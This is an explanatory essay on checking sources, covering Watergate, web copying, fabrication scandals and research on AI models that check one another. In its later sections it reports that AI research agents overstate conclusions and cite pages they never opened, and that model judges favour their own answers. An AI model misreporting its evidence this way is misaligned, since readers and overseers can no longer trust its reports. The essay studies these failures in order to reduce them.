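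The reporters believed four people had confirmed the story. Perry's *Watergate Case Study* reconstructs most of what happened, and Daily Kos' *The hazards of journalism* quotes the reporters' explanation from their book, *All the President's Men*.

| Source | How the reporters got confirmation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan | They took his hints to mean that he had named Haldeman to the grand jury | They never asked what the grand jury had asked him or how he had answered |
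| An FBI agent | Bernstein asked, "Are you sure it's Haldeman?" | The question supplied the name and left out the testimony |
| A Justice Department lawyer | He was to stay silent on the phone if the story was right and hang up if it was wrong | Somebody reversed the signals, and his warning sounded like a yes |
| Deep Throat | Woodward relied on a code | The code took the place of a clear statement |

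The agent's answer should have worried them. He agreed that it was "John Haldeman", but Haldeman went by Bob, and John was the first name of Ehrlichman, another top Nixon aide. When Bernstein called back, the agent said he could never remember first names.

The reporters wrote that the lawyer got the signal instructions backwards, but the lawyer later told Barry Sussman, the Post's city editor, that he had given the signal for "deny" and Bernstein had misunderstood it. Either way, a signal with only two values gave them no way to notice the misunderstanding. If the lawyer had said even one sentence about what Sloan told the grand jury, the mistake would probably have come out.

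Sloan's lawyer denied the story on television that morning. The White House had often attacked the Post's stories without contradicting them, but this time it could plainly say the paper was wrong. In his diary for that day (1972), Haldeman noted the press secretary's "good strong denial". When the reporters went back to Sloan, they gathered that Haldeman had controlled the fund but that the subject had never come up in Sloan's testimony. An open question to Sloan the day before, such as "What did the grand jury ask you about Haldeman?", would have been more useful than the other three confirmations combined.

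The sources may also have been less independent than they looked. Deep Throat was Mark Felt, a senior FBI official. Feldstein (2004) quotes the historian Stanley Kutler, who found that the Post's reporting closely tracked the FBI's work and relied mainly on raw FBI reports. If Felt and the FBI agent both knew about Haldeman from the same files, their agreement confirmed only what was in the files, which could still have been wrong.

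### Mollenhoff's objection

In 1981 another Post reporter, Janet Cooke, won a Pulitzer Prize for "Jimmy's World", an article about an eight-year-old heroin addict she had made up. The article quoted real officials on the city's drug problem, but none of them said anything about the boy. Their quotes gave the story authority without supporting its central claim, much as a research agent's citation can lead to a real page on the right subject that doesn't contain the cited fact.

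In *Weighing Sources* (Nieman Reports, 1981), Clark Mollenhoff, an investigative reporter turned journalism professor, disputes the myth that Deep Throat was a sound second source for the Watergate reporting. By Woodward's account, Deep Throat mostly listened to what the reporter already knew and indicated whether it was right or wrong. Mollenhoff argues that Woodward and Bernstein could have collected a third, fourth and fifth source the same way, by repeating their story until enough people said it was about right. Some people may confirm a story to appear better informed than they are, and others to please the reporter. Mollenhoff contrasts this with police work, in which officers rarely tell an informant what they know and instead make the informant describe what happened in enough physical detail to check it against other evidence.

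He also objects to counting sources without weighing them. He writes that a direct witness with no ulterior motive and a record of credibility is better than five people relaying second- or third-hand accounts.

Mollenhoff was too hard on Deep Throat. He suspected that the man might not exist, but Felt was real and in a position to know. Felt also sometimes volunteered information. For example, Time reports that he told Woodward about Nixon's threat to use leftover campaign money to hurt the Post. But the Haldeman story supports Mollenhoff's main point, because three of its four confirmations came from people who were only asked to agree.

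A well-informed source can still mislead, especially if reporters rely on too few others. Before the Iraq war, Judith Miller of the New York Times published stories about weapons of mass destruction that, according to Enkin, came from a source with a strong interest in regime change. The Times later admitted that it might have relied too heavily on one source. A second person who had heard about the weapons from that same source would have satisfied a careless reading of the two-source rule without making the stories any more reliable.

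Editors who defend the rule treat two sources as a minimum, not as proof. Enkin calls two sources best practice but says that the decision also depends on how valuable the information is, what other corroboration exists and how good the source is. She thinks several major codes are vague about the rule partly because so much depends on judgment. Online, she adds, the "two sources" may be two blogs asserting the same thing. Reuters similarly tells reporters to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. In these editors' view, the rule is useful because it makes a reporter in a hurry stop and make another call. Mollenhoff would agree, as long as the reporter asks the right question on that call.

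### What a second source is worth

Probability shows how much of a second source's value depends on independence. Suppose that a source asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Before anyone speaks, the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an assertion multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

**0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4**

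The odds become 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable source independently asserts the claim, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

Now suppose that the second source copies the first source half the time and judges independently otherwise. If the first source asserts a true claim, the second also asserts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the claim is false, that probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second assertion therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, raising them from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or 86 per cent.

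The general formula uses *a* for the probability that a source asserts a true claim, *b* for the probability that it asserts a false one, and *c* for the share of the time that the second source copies:

**Odds after both assertions = starting odds × (a ÷ b) × [c + (1 − c)a] ÷ [c + (1 − c)b]**

| Second source | Multiplies the odds by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% |
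| Independent | 4 | 94% |
| Copies half the time | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always copies | 1 | 80% |
| Agrees with whatever the reporter suggests | 1 | 80% |

The last row illustrates Mollenhoff's objection. If people are as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, their confirmations leave the odds unchanged, however many of them the reporter calls. The calculation also supports his preference for a direct witness. One assertion from a witness who asserts a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05 raises the claim's probability from 50 to 95 per cent. Five people who all repeat a single source, whose corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, raise it only to 80 per cent.

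Surprising claims need more evidence. If a claim has only a one in ten chance of being true to begin with, one source raises the probability to 31 per cent. A second source that half-copies the first raises it to 40 per cent, while an independent second source raises it to 64 per cent. So even two independent sources of this quality aren't enough for an accusation that seemed unlikely at the start.

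### Many pages, one origin

On the web, copying is normal. News sites reprint agency stories, other sites rewrite them, and companies send the same press release to everyone. A retrieval-augmented system looks for pages that match its query, and if one version of a story matches well, its copies will too. A search about the ferry case might return these nine pages:

| Page | Date given | Where the date came from |
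|---|---|---|
| Regulator's notice | 3 March | The regulator's own decision |
| Company's statement | 3 March | The regulator's letter to the company |
| Newspaper item | 13 March | The notice, misprinted |
| Five websites | 13 March | The newspaper |
| Online encyclopedia | 13 March | One of the five websites |

A system that counted pages would choose 13 March by seven to two. But all seven pages got the date from one newspaper, which got it from the notice. A system that traced the date back could attribute the disagreement to one copied typing error rather than a real conflict between sources.

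Before the Associated Press picks up another outlet's anonymously sourced story, its rules require a genuine effort to get the information on the record or at least confirm it through its own reporting. If the AP uses the material anyway, it must credit the outlet that had it first, which lets readers see that there is still only one source.

Software can detect simple copying by comparing wording. It splits each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs two pages share by the number of distinct runs across both. A reprint scores close to 1, while separately written accounts score close to 0 unless they quote the same passage at length. A thorough paraphrase also scores close to 0, so this method misses much of the rewriting that language models make easy.

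Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying. Suppose a newspaper misprints a date 2 per cent of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong dates. Two papers that worked independently would print the same wrong date with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 25,000. If one had copied the other, the probability would be 0.02, or 1 in 50, 500 times higher. A match on the right date is almost no evidence of copying, because independent papers would nearly always agree on it too.

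A system can use this clue only if it can identify the wrong answers, which is often the problem it is meant to solve. It can start with facts it can check against an original document and look for pages that share errors about them. It can then treat those pages as probable copies on facts it can't check. Neither method detects two reporters who wrote separate stories after the same press conference. To detect that, the system has to look in each story for how the reporter got the information.

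### When AI models check one another

A developer can ask a second AI model whether a claim is right instead of looking for a second source. This takes little effort, but the second model may not be independent, even if it comes from another company. Models learn from overlapping text, and they often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.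 Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

In one standout pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. By the same reasoning as for the misprinted dates, the two models very probably have a common origin.

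Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will give the correct answer and be marked as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most, because they have few other errors. It probably can't explain all of the agreement, since weaker models also share errors.

Multiple-choice questions test what a model remembers, whereas a citation checker can read the source. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to citation checking, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The study had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 such pairs and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale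 where 0 means that knowing one model's errors doesn't help predict the other's and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same pairs.

Kohli converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

**Effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)**

For nine models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models barely helps, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for any panel whose errors are positively correlated. In the two-source calculation, the correlation between equally reliable sources is the share of the time that one copies the other. Kohli's models therefore behave roughly like sources that copy each other two-fifths of the time.

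The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the majority 77.7 per cent. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the first 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Agreement was still informative, since unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent of their unanimous answers. People also often disagree about these sentence pairs, so the models would probably do better on a plain question such as whether a notice contains a date.

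*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a different field. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one, because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

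Choosing a checker from another company helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then:

**Share of false claims that both accept = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))**

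If one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims, another accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.5 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With those correlations, both checkers would accept 2.9 per cent of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2 per cent if they came from different families. Switching families therefore removes about a quarter of the shared errors, but leaves more than four times as many as there would be if the errors were independent. Keeping the same family and halving the weaker checker's error rate would reduce shared errors slightly more, to 2.0 per cent of false claims.

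The benefit was even less clear in the actual measurements, which covered 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. With one kind of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same family. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. Differences in accuracy between individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same company. A developer should therefore choose an accurate checker first, and count it as a small bonus if the checker comes from a different company.

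### Models that favour their own answers

Using the same model as writer and checker adds another problem, *self-preference*, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a language model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that leading models could recognize their own text and preferred it. The better a model recognized its own text, the stronger the preference, and further training could increase both recognition and preference.

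An evaluator that prefers its own work may be biased, or the work may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for failing to separate these explanations. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be judging correctly.

Later tests try to control for this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines judges that grade answers against a list of specific requirements, which should leave less room for taste. It uses a ratio to compare how judges treat their own answers and those of other models, and a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. Familiar wording didn't account for the effect. Among the answers whose wording was most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming tasks, but only 1.03 for medical ones. For programming answers that a judge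 recognized as its own, it was 1.88.

A model can also grade its own errors too leniently without recognizing them as its own. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, counting each judge's own answer to a question as the correct one. When a judge had made the same mistake as the model it was grading, it marked the mistake as correct. Judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not prevent this.

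### What an AI system would have to do

To apply the two-source rule usefully, an AI agent would first trace each claim to its origin. When it saves a passage and its URL, it can also record the claim's apparent source, such as a regulator's decision, a reporter's interview, a news agency story, or a press release, or note that the page doesn't state one. If the page names or links to an earlier source, the agent should open that source and do the same there. If it can't find the origin, it shouldn't assume that the page is independent.

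The system should then count origins rather than pages. In the ferry search, all nine pages trace back to one origin, the regulator. One origin is enough for the date of the regulator's own decision, as the BBC's guidance accepted a single agency report of a White House statement. If the claim is that the company deliberately hid its prices, the system should look for someone who learned this another way, such as an employee who saw the internal documents. If it can't find anyone, it can still report the claim and name its only source.

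When the system asks another model to check a claim, it should ask an open question and withhold the draft answer. A leading question such as "The regulator closed its investigation on 3 March. Is that right?" invites the kind of assent that misled Bernstein. If the system instead asks "Which parts of the case does this notice close, and when?", the checker has to find the date and the scope of the closure for itself. The system can then compare that answer with the draft and examine any difference. Magazine checkers do much the same when they ask a source about the information in a quote without reading the quote aloud.

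Gorbett and colleagues also suggest testing a checker by presenting a claim and its opposite separately. If the checker accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more, one of the two answers must be wrong, and the system can detect the error without doing any arithmetic. The same test would work for "The part about refunds is still open" and "The part about refunds is closed." It doesn't catch a checker that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

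Open questions prevent a checker from simply agreeing, but they don't make its errors independent. The models Kim and colleagues studied chose the same wrong answers without having seen each other's. Checks should therefore use different evidence, not just different models. One checker might read the regulator's notice, another might read the company's statement, and ordinary software can count the months between two dates, so a misprint in the newspaper can't affect any of the three checks.

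## Errors that survive when every sentence matches its source

A report can mislead readers even when every sentence matches its source. Its sources may be false, it may omit evidence against its claims, or its conclusion may be stronger than its evidence. Two magazines with professional fact-checkers have published notorious articles with false sources and missing evidence. Researchers have recently measured how often AI systems overstate their conclusions.

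### A reporter who made things up

On 19 December 2018, Der Spiegel announced that its reporter Claas Relotius had falsified articles despite the magazine's large checking department. He had written or co-written about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website since 2014 and had won around 40 journalism prizes. A commission of three people, two of them from the magazine, investigated how he had got away with it. Its final report is Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019).

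Around 50 people in the department verified texts, most of them on subjects they knew well. The society desk, which published Relotius's long narrative articles, was an exception. One checker, with a half-time colleague, handled its articles whether about Iraq or Arizona, and he seldom consulted the specialists. The magazine's rules also required less verification for descriptions of places and social settings than for news.

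For such scenes, the checker often had only Relotius's word. When a detail was impossible to verify, Relotius said he had seen it himself or had read the files on the spot. He pointed the checker to trivial problems and told him not to bother with other facts because the local police had supplied them. An article could match the reporter's account because he had invented both. The blogger ayjay, in *advice for der spiegel*, quotes the magazine's admission that this kind of reporting depends on "fundamental trust" in the journalist.

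Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism said in Bangor Daily News (2018) that such checking may spot inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. The heads of the checking department were harder on themselves, concluding that very careful work could have exposed Relotius if somebody had been sceptical of him from the start. Colleagues who rechecked his articles found glaring factual errors that the original checker had missed. Both views are reasonable. Checkers can't easily prove that a private conversation took place, but a writer who invents conversations may also get names, dates and places wrong, and enough of those errors should make an editor suspicious.

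Der Spiegel's commission found that the magazine had received three clear warnings. In November 2015 a reader used Google to check an article about a British woman who had kept a First World War shell as a vase, and emailed a list of errors. The email went to the chief editor and the head of the society desk, but the reader got no answer. In April 2017 a Spiegel TV crew found one of two boys in Iraq whom Relotius had described as brothers. The boys probably weren't brothers, and the one the crew found had a different name and was in a different prison. Relotius talked his way out of it. The crew didn't pursue the matter, partly because they assumed the checkers had verified the article, so the magazine's reputation for checking helped protect a false story.

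The third warning came from Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter who had written an article with Relotius about the Mexican border in November 2018. Relotius's part described a militiaman called Chris Jaeger, but Moreno found a New York Times story that gave the man's name as Chris Maloof. Moreno sent his evidence to the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. The head of the desk gave Moreno's allegations to Relotius, who then invented a defence.

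Moreno then went to see the people in the story. He drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona, found another militiaman, Tim Foley, and showed him a photo of Relotius. Foley didn't recognize him. Maloof didn't know Relotius either, and showed Moreno that his hands didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described.

Moreno filmed both conversations, but Relotius answered with an email from Foley's wife that he had altered so that it seemed to confirm his visit. He also had an email from another supposed militiaman. To show how easy such evidence was to fake, Moreno had a friend create an address that differed from the militiaman's by one digit, and the editors received a message from it vouching for everything Relotius said. Relotius confessed on 13 December, the day the magazine opened his email account and found the real message from Foley's wife.

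The magazine immediately assigned specialist checkers to the society desk's articles. The desk's checker left at his own request, and two of Relotius's former superiors gave up their posts. The commission proposed choosing one article at random each week for a deeper check, in which the author would hand over notes, photos and contact details for the people in the story. Assuming 50 articles per issue, each equally likely to be chosen, someone who wrote 60 articles would have a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of facing at least one such check. The commission also proposed leaving one random article unchecked each week, so that writers couldn't count on the checkers to fix careless work.

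### Experts who don't exist

AI makes it easier for people outside a newsroom to plant false sources. In September 2026, the trade publication Press Gazette investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026). Forbes, Vice, Glamour and other outlets had quoted her more than 30 times in the preceding months, on subjects from sunlight to retirement. Press Gazette's analysis suggested that her photograph and much of her output were AI-generated, and Waugh couldn't verify that she existed. Her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her after learning that her details were false.

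Two months earlier, *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) reported that Qwoted had banned hundreds of public relations agencies, executives and experts. Some appeared not to exist, while others used AI to write their answers or commented on subjects they knew little about. One was "James Allen", a finance expert quoted by CBS News, the New York Post and Business Insider. The usual motive is to get a link from a reputable outlet along with the quote, which can move the sponsor's website up in Google's results.

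A research agent that quotes Nicolaou and cites Forbes would pass a support check, because the article contains the quote. A search for a second source might find Vice and Glamour, which would make her look even more credible. The agent should instead check whether she exists by looking for evidence of her work on pages that neither quote her nor promote the company behind her. Waugh found no sign of Nicolaou's practice online, which is a good reason not to use the quote, though it doesn't prove that she is invented.

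### The people Rolling Stone didn't call

An article can also mislead by leaving something out. Der Spiegel's commission describes an article about an adventurous search for a German who claimed to be chief of a jungle tribe. At the end, the writer meets him by chance in a shopping centre. The writer had actually run into him on the first day of the trip, before the search began. Both meetings took place, but mentioning the first would have ruined the story.

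Rolling Stone's omissions did far more harm. On 19 November 2014 it published "A Rape on Campus", in which a University of Virginia student it called Jackie described a gang rape at a fraternity house two years earlier. The magazine effectively retracted her account on 5 December. After a four-month investigation, the police said they had found no substantive basis for the article's account. Columbia Journalism School's review, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *Rolling Stone’s investigation*, found no evidence that the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had invented anything. She had relied on what Jackie told her without verifying it.

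The magazine's checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, who corrected details of her account. The call showed that the article matched what Jackie said, but not that the events had happened. The other support also came from Jackie. A university employee had mentioned the case to a Senate committee, and a former suitemate confirmed that Jackie had told her about it four months after the alleged attack. The checker also believed, mistakenly, that the university considered the story true.

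Jackie had told Erdely that three friends met her that night, and that two of them worried about what reporting a rape would do to their social lives. Rolling Stone printed quotes attributed to the friends under pseudonyms without having spoken to any of them. The checker wrote beside one friend's quote, "Put this on Jackie? Any way we can confirm with him?" She raised the problem with Erdely and the editor, Sean Woods, who decided that they didn't need to tell readers they had never contacted him. The checker didn't take it to the head of the checking department.

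All three friends later said they would have talked to Erdely. They would have denied the quotes and told her that Jackie had described her date that night as a student from her chemistry class, not the lifeguard in the article. The police couldn't find anyone with the name Jackie had given the friends. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What was the single point of failure at Rolling Stone?* (2015), Steve Coll, one of the reviewers, said that one failure did stand out. In the review, he and his colleagues call the decision to go ahead without the three friends the most consequential one.

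The fraternity had no useful chance to respond, because Erdely asked its officers to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving them the date or the details. The checker didn't go over the account with them either. After publication, the fraternity searched its bank records and social media and said it had held no party that night. It also compared its membership lists with the university pool's employment records and said none of its members had worked there as a lifeguard.

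Columbia Journalism Review's investigators blamed Rolling Stone's methods, not a lack of staff or money. They recommended that the magazine restrict pseudonyms, check damaging claims with the people concerned, and give those people enough detail to answer. The magazine's senior editors all believed their system didn't need to change. They were partly right, since the checker had asked the right question. But her question had no effect because the writer and editor whose work she was checking could dismiss it without her boss hearing about it.

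### Measuring overstated conclusions

Smoothed conclusions are harder to see than a missing phone call, because the contrary evidence may be in the documents the report cites. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) built SmoothScore, a tool to detect them. They count an overstated conclusion as smoothed only if it draws on several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it.

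The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It keeps every qualification, since dropping one would make a careful claim look overstated.
2. A "support agent" goes through each document the report cites and copies out passages that back the claim. A "skeptic agent" goes through the same documents for passages that contradict it, limit it, or report success with a rival approach.
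3. The system groups the passages by topic, so that findings about the same part of the claim are side by side.
4. Another model, the judge, reads the claim and the grouped passages and gives a score from 1 to 5.

The judge doesn't simply count passages for and against, because five passages may repeat one finding and a minor exception may take up several pages. Instead, the score reflects how much the claim would have to change to match the evidence. Suppose that a report concludes, "A second operator lowers ferry prices":

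| Score | Change needed | What the cited documents might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Prices fell on almost every route studied |
| 2 | Add a caveat | Prices fell, except briefly in winter |
| 3 | Revise an important part | Prices fell only on short routes |
| 4 | Recast the conclusion | Prices fell on half the routes and rose on the others |
| 5 | Replace it | The studies measured punctuality, not prices |

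Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets, choosing questions that required combining many sources. They scored about 5,700 claims, treating 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The ranges below run from each system's lowest result on any dataset to its highest:

| System | Materially smoothed claims | Severely smoothed claims |
|---|---|---|
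| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

At least 22 per cent of claims were materially smoothed in every case. Very few scored 5, so most of the overstated conclusions had a sound core. Some combined findings that nobody had tested together. For example, one report claimed that three techniques would jointly keep a large model fast, although its sources had examined each one separately. Others omitted the conditions under which a result held, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Smoothing was more pronounced when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because that wording leads the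 system to pick one.

Gemini's reports drew on 31 to 49 documents each on average, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna's, which gave the skeptic agent more material to find objections in. But the number of documents doesn't explain much by itself. It had almost no correlation with smoothing among reports from the same system, and QUEST did badly with only about ten documents per report.

A simpler explanation is that the agents don't read most of the pages they cite. On one dataset, Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. Sonnet 5 requested the full page for only 2 per cent of its citations. An excerpt may include a study's main result but not the later paragraph that qualifies it.

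To test this explanation, the researchers had both models write their reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence:

| What the model received | Luna: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
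| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the two changes removed more than half of the material smoothing. That makes sense because a model can't preserve a qualification that isn't in its input, and it may drop one that is there unless instructed to keep it. The new reports were longer and contained almost as many conclusions, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. Singha Roy and colleagues also say that the main conclusions tended to survive with better qualifications, but they base this on reading examples rather than measuring it.

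### How far to trust the score

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them, and they gave the same score 58 per cent of the time. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with the first researcher about as often, giving the same score on 56 per cent of claims and a score within one point on 93 per cent.

A one-point difference matters when it decides whether a claim counts as materially smoothed. Of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, the first researcher scored only 62 per cent that high. An editor who acted on every flag would therefore rewrite many claims that a careful reader considers acceptable. The score is more useful for choosing which conclusions to reread than for deciding which ones to change.

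Comparisons between systems have a different problem. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges on the same 73 claims:

| Judge | Average for Luna | Average for Gemini Deep Research | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1.96 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |

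All the judges ranked Luna ahead of Gemini, but the gap was about twice as large in the AI judges' ratings as in the researcher's. Self-preference probably doesn't explain this, because Google's own model rated Google's research agent more harshly than GPT-5 did. With so few claims per system, chance could account for some of the difference. The ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap, and a stricter judge would have produced much higher percentages for every system.

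SmoothScore also accepts the cited documents without checking them. If a report cites three favorable studies and omits ten failures, the skeptic agent never sees the failures. It also wouldn't detect that a cited expert doesn't exist. A low score means only that a conclusion fits the report's sources, not that those sources are well chosen or true.

### What a search can find

Like a magazine checker's calls to the people in an article, the skeptic agent is meant to find objections before publication. But those people know things that aren't in the file, and anyone the article accuses has a strong reason to bring them up. The fraternity could search its own bank records and Foley could say that he had never met Relotius, while another model reading the same documents could do neither.

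| Question | Where the answer was | Could a web search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the militiaman really called Jaeger? | A New York Times story | Yes |
| Had Relotius met him? | The man himself | No |
| Did Jackie's friends say what the article quoted? | The friends | No, though Facebook might have revealed who they were |
| Did the fraternity hold a party that night? | Its bank records and social media | Perhaps, from public posts |
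| Is Nicolaou a practising therapist? | Evidence of a practice, if one exists | A search can raise doubts but not settle the question |

An AI system could do more than the skeptic agent by searching beyond the documents a report cites. Some of the evidence against Relotius was online for years. In 2014 the Swiss magazine NZZ Folio had to correct one of his articles and stopped working with him. Der Spiegel's commission notes that a search before hiring him could have found this. An automated search for every name and event in his articles might have found enough contradictions to justify a phone call. It would also have raised false alarms, since reporters sometimes change names to protect people.

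Software can also give a writer the contrary evidence before the report is finished. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the passages that the support and skeptic agents had collected. Scores on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Giving the models the full documents instead raised scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points, and required them to read five to ten times as much text. GPT-5 also graded these reports, but on criteria unrelated to smoothing.

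Contacting people is harder to automate. Software can already do it for simple facts, as when Google's Duplex phoned businesses to confirm their opening hours. Asking about a crime is harder because the caller has to decide how much to reveal, whether to promise confidentiality, and what to ask when the answer is unexpected. A reply also doesn't prove that a claim is true, as Relotius's altered email showed. If an agent wrote to an invented expert at the address on her profile, whoever had invented her could write back and confirm everything.

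A research agent can still list the claims that no document settles, identify who would know, find a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the source in doubt, and draft specific questions for a person to send. If nobody asks, the report should state that it relies on one person's account. One draft of Erdely's article included a sentence about Jackie's refusal to give the lifeguard's full name, but Woods cut it.

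## How well people check what an AI has written

Most AI research tools leave the checking to the user, providing links after their sentences and a general warning that the system can make mistakes. To catch an error this way, the user has to doubt a claim, open its source and notice that the source doesn't support it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answers, but few measured whether they doubted or checked them.

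### Following wrong advice

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some worked alone, while others could ask a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to the rest. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people working alone solved about 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed over 90 per cent of its correct advice and about 80 per cent of its wrong advice, so they could barely distinguish one from the other.

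Relying on the chatbot still improved accuracy on average. It raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so even a chatbot that was right half the time would raise the average from 46 to 51 per cent. Ignoring it would have been better only if it had been wrong on more than five puzzles in eight. Someone who wants a quick answer can therefore reasonably trust a system that is usually right. But a checker has to find the wrong answers, and the people who opened the chat accepted four out of five of those.

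People solving puzzles were more confident when they had access to a chatbot, although it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). When the researchers rewarded accuracy and told people after each puzzle whether they had got it right, people overrode the chatbot's wrong advice far more often. Readers of an AI-written report don't get that feedback.

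A checker also needs to admit when the evidence doesn't settle a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when accuracy earned them money. The AI in those experiments was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a system that is usually right.

### Missing errors because they are rare

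Researchers who studied radiologists and airport baggage screeners found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. People get used to answering "no", so they also raise fewer false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When the students knew that only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average.

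Adding reviewers made this slightly worse. If each of three people has a 48.9 per cent chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, and they judge independently, the chance that at least two of them recognize it is:

**0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.484**

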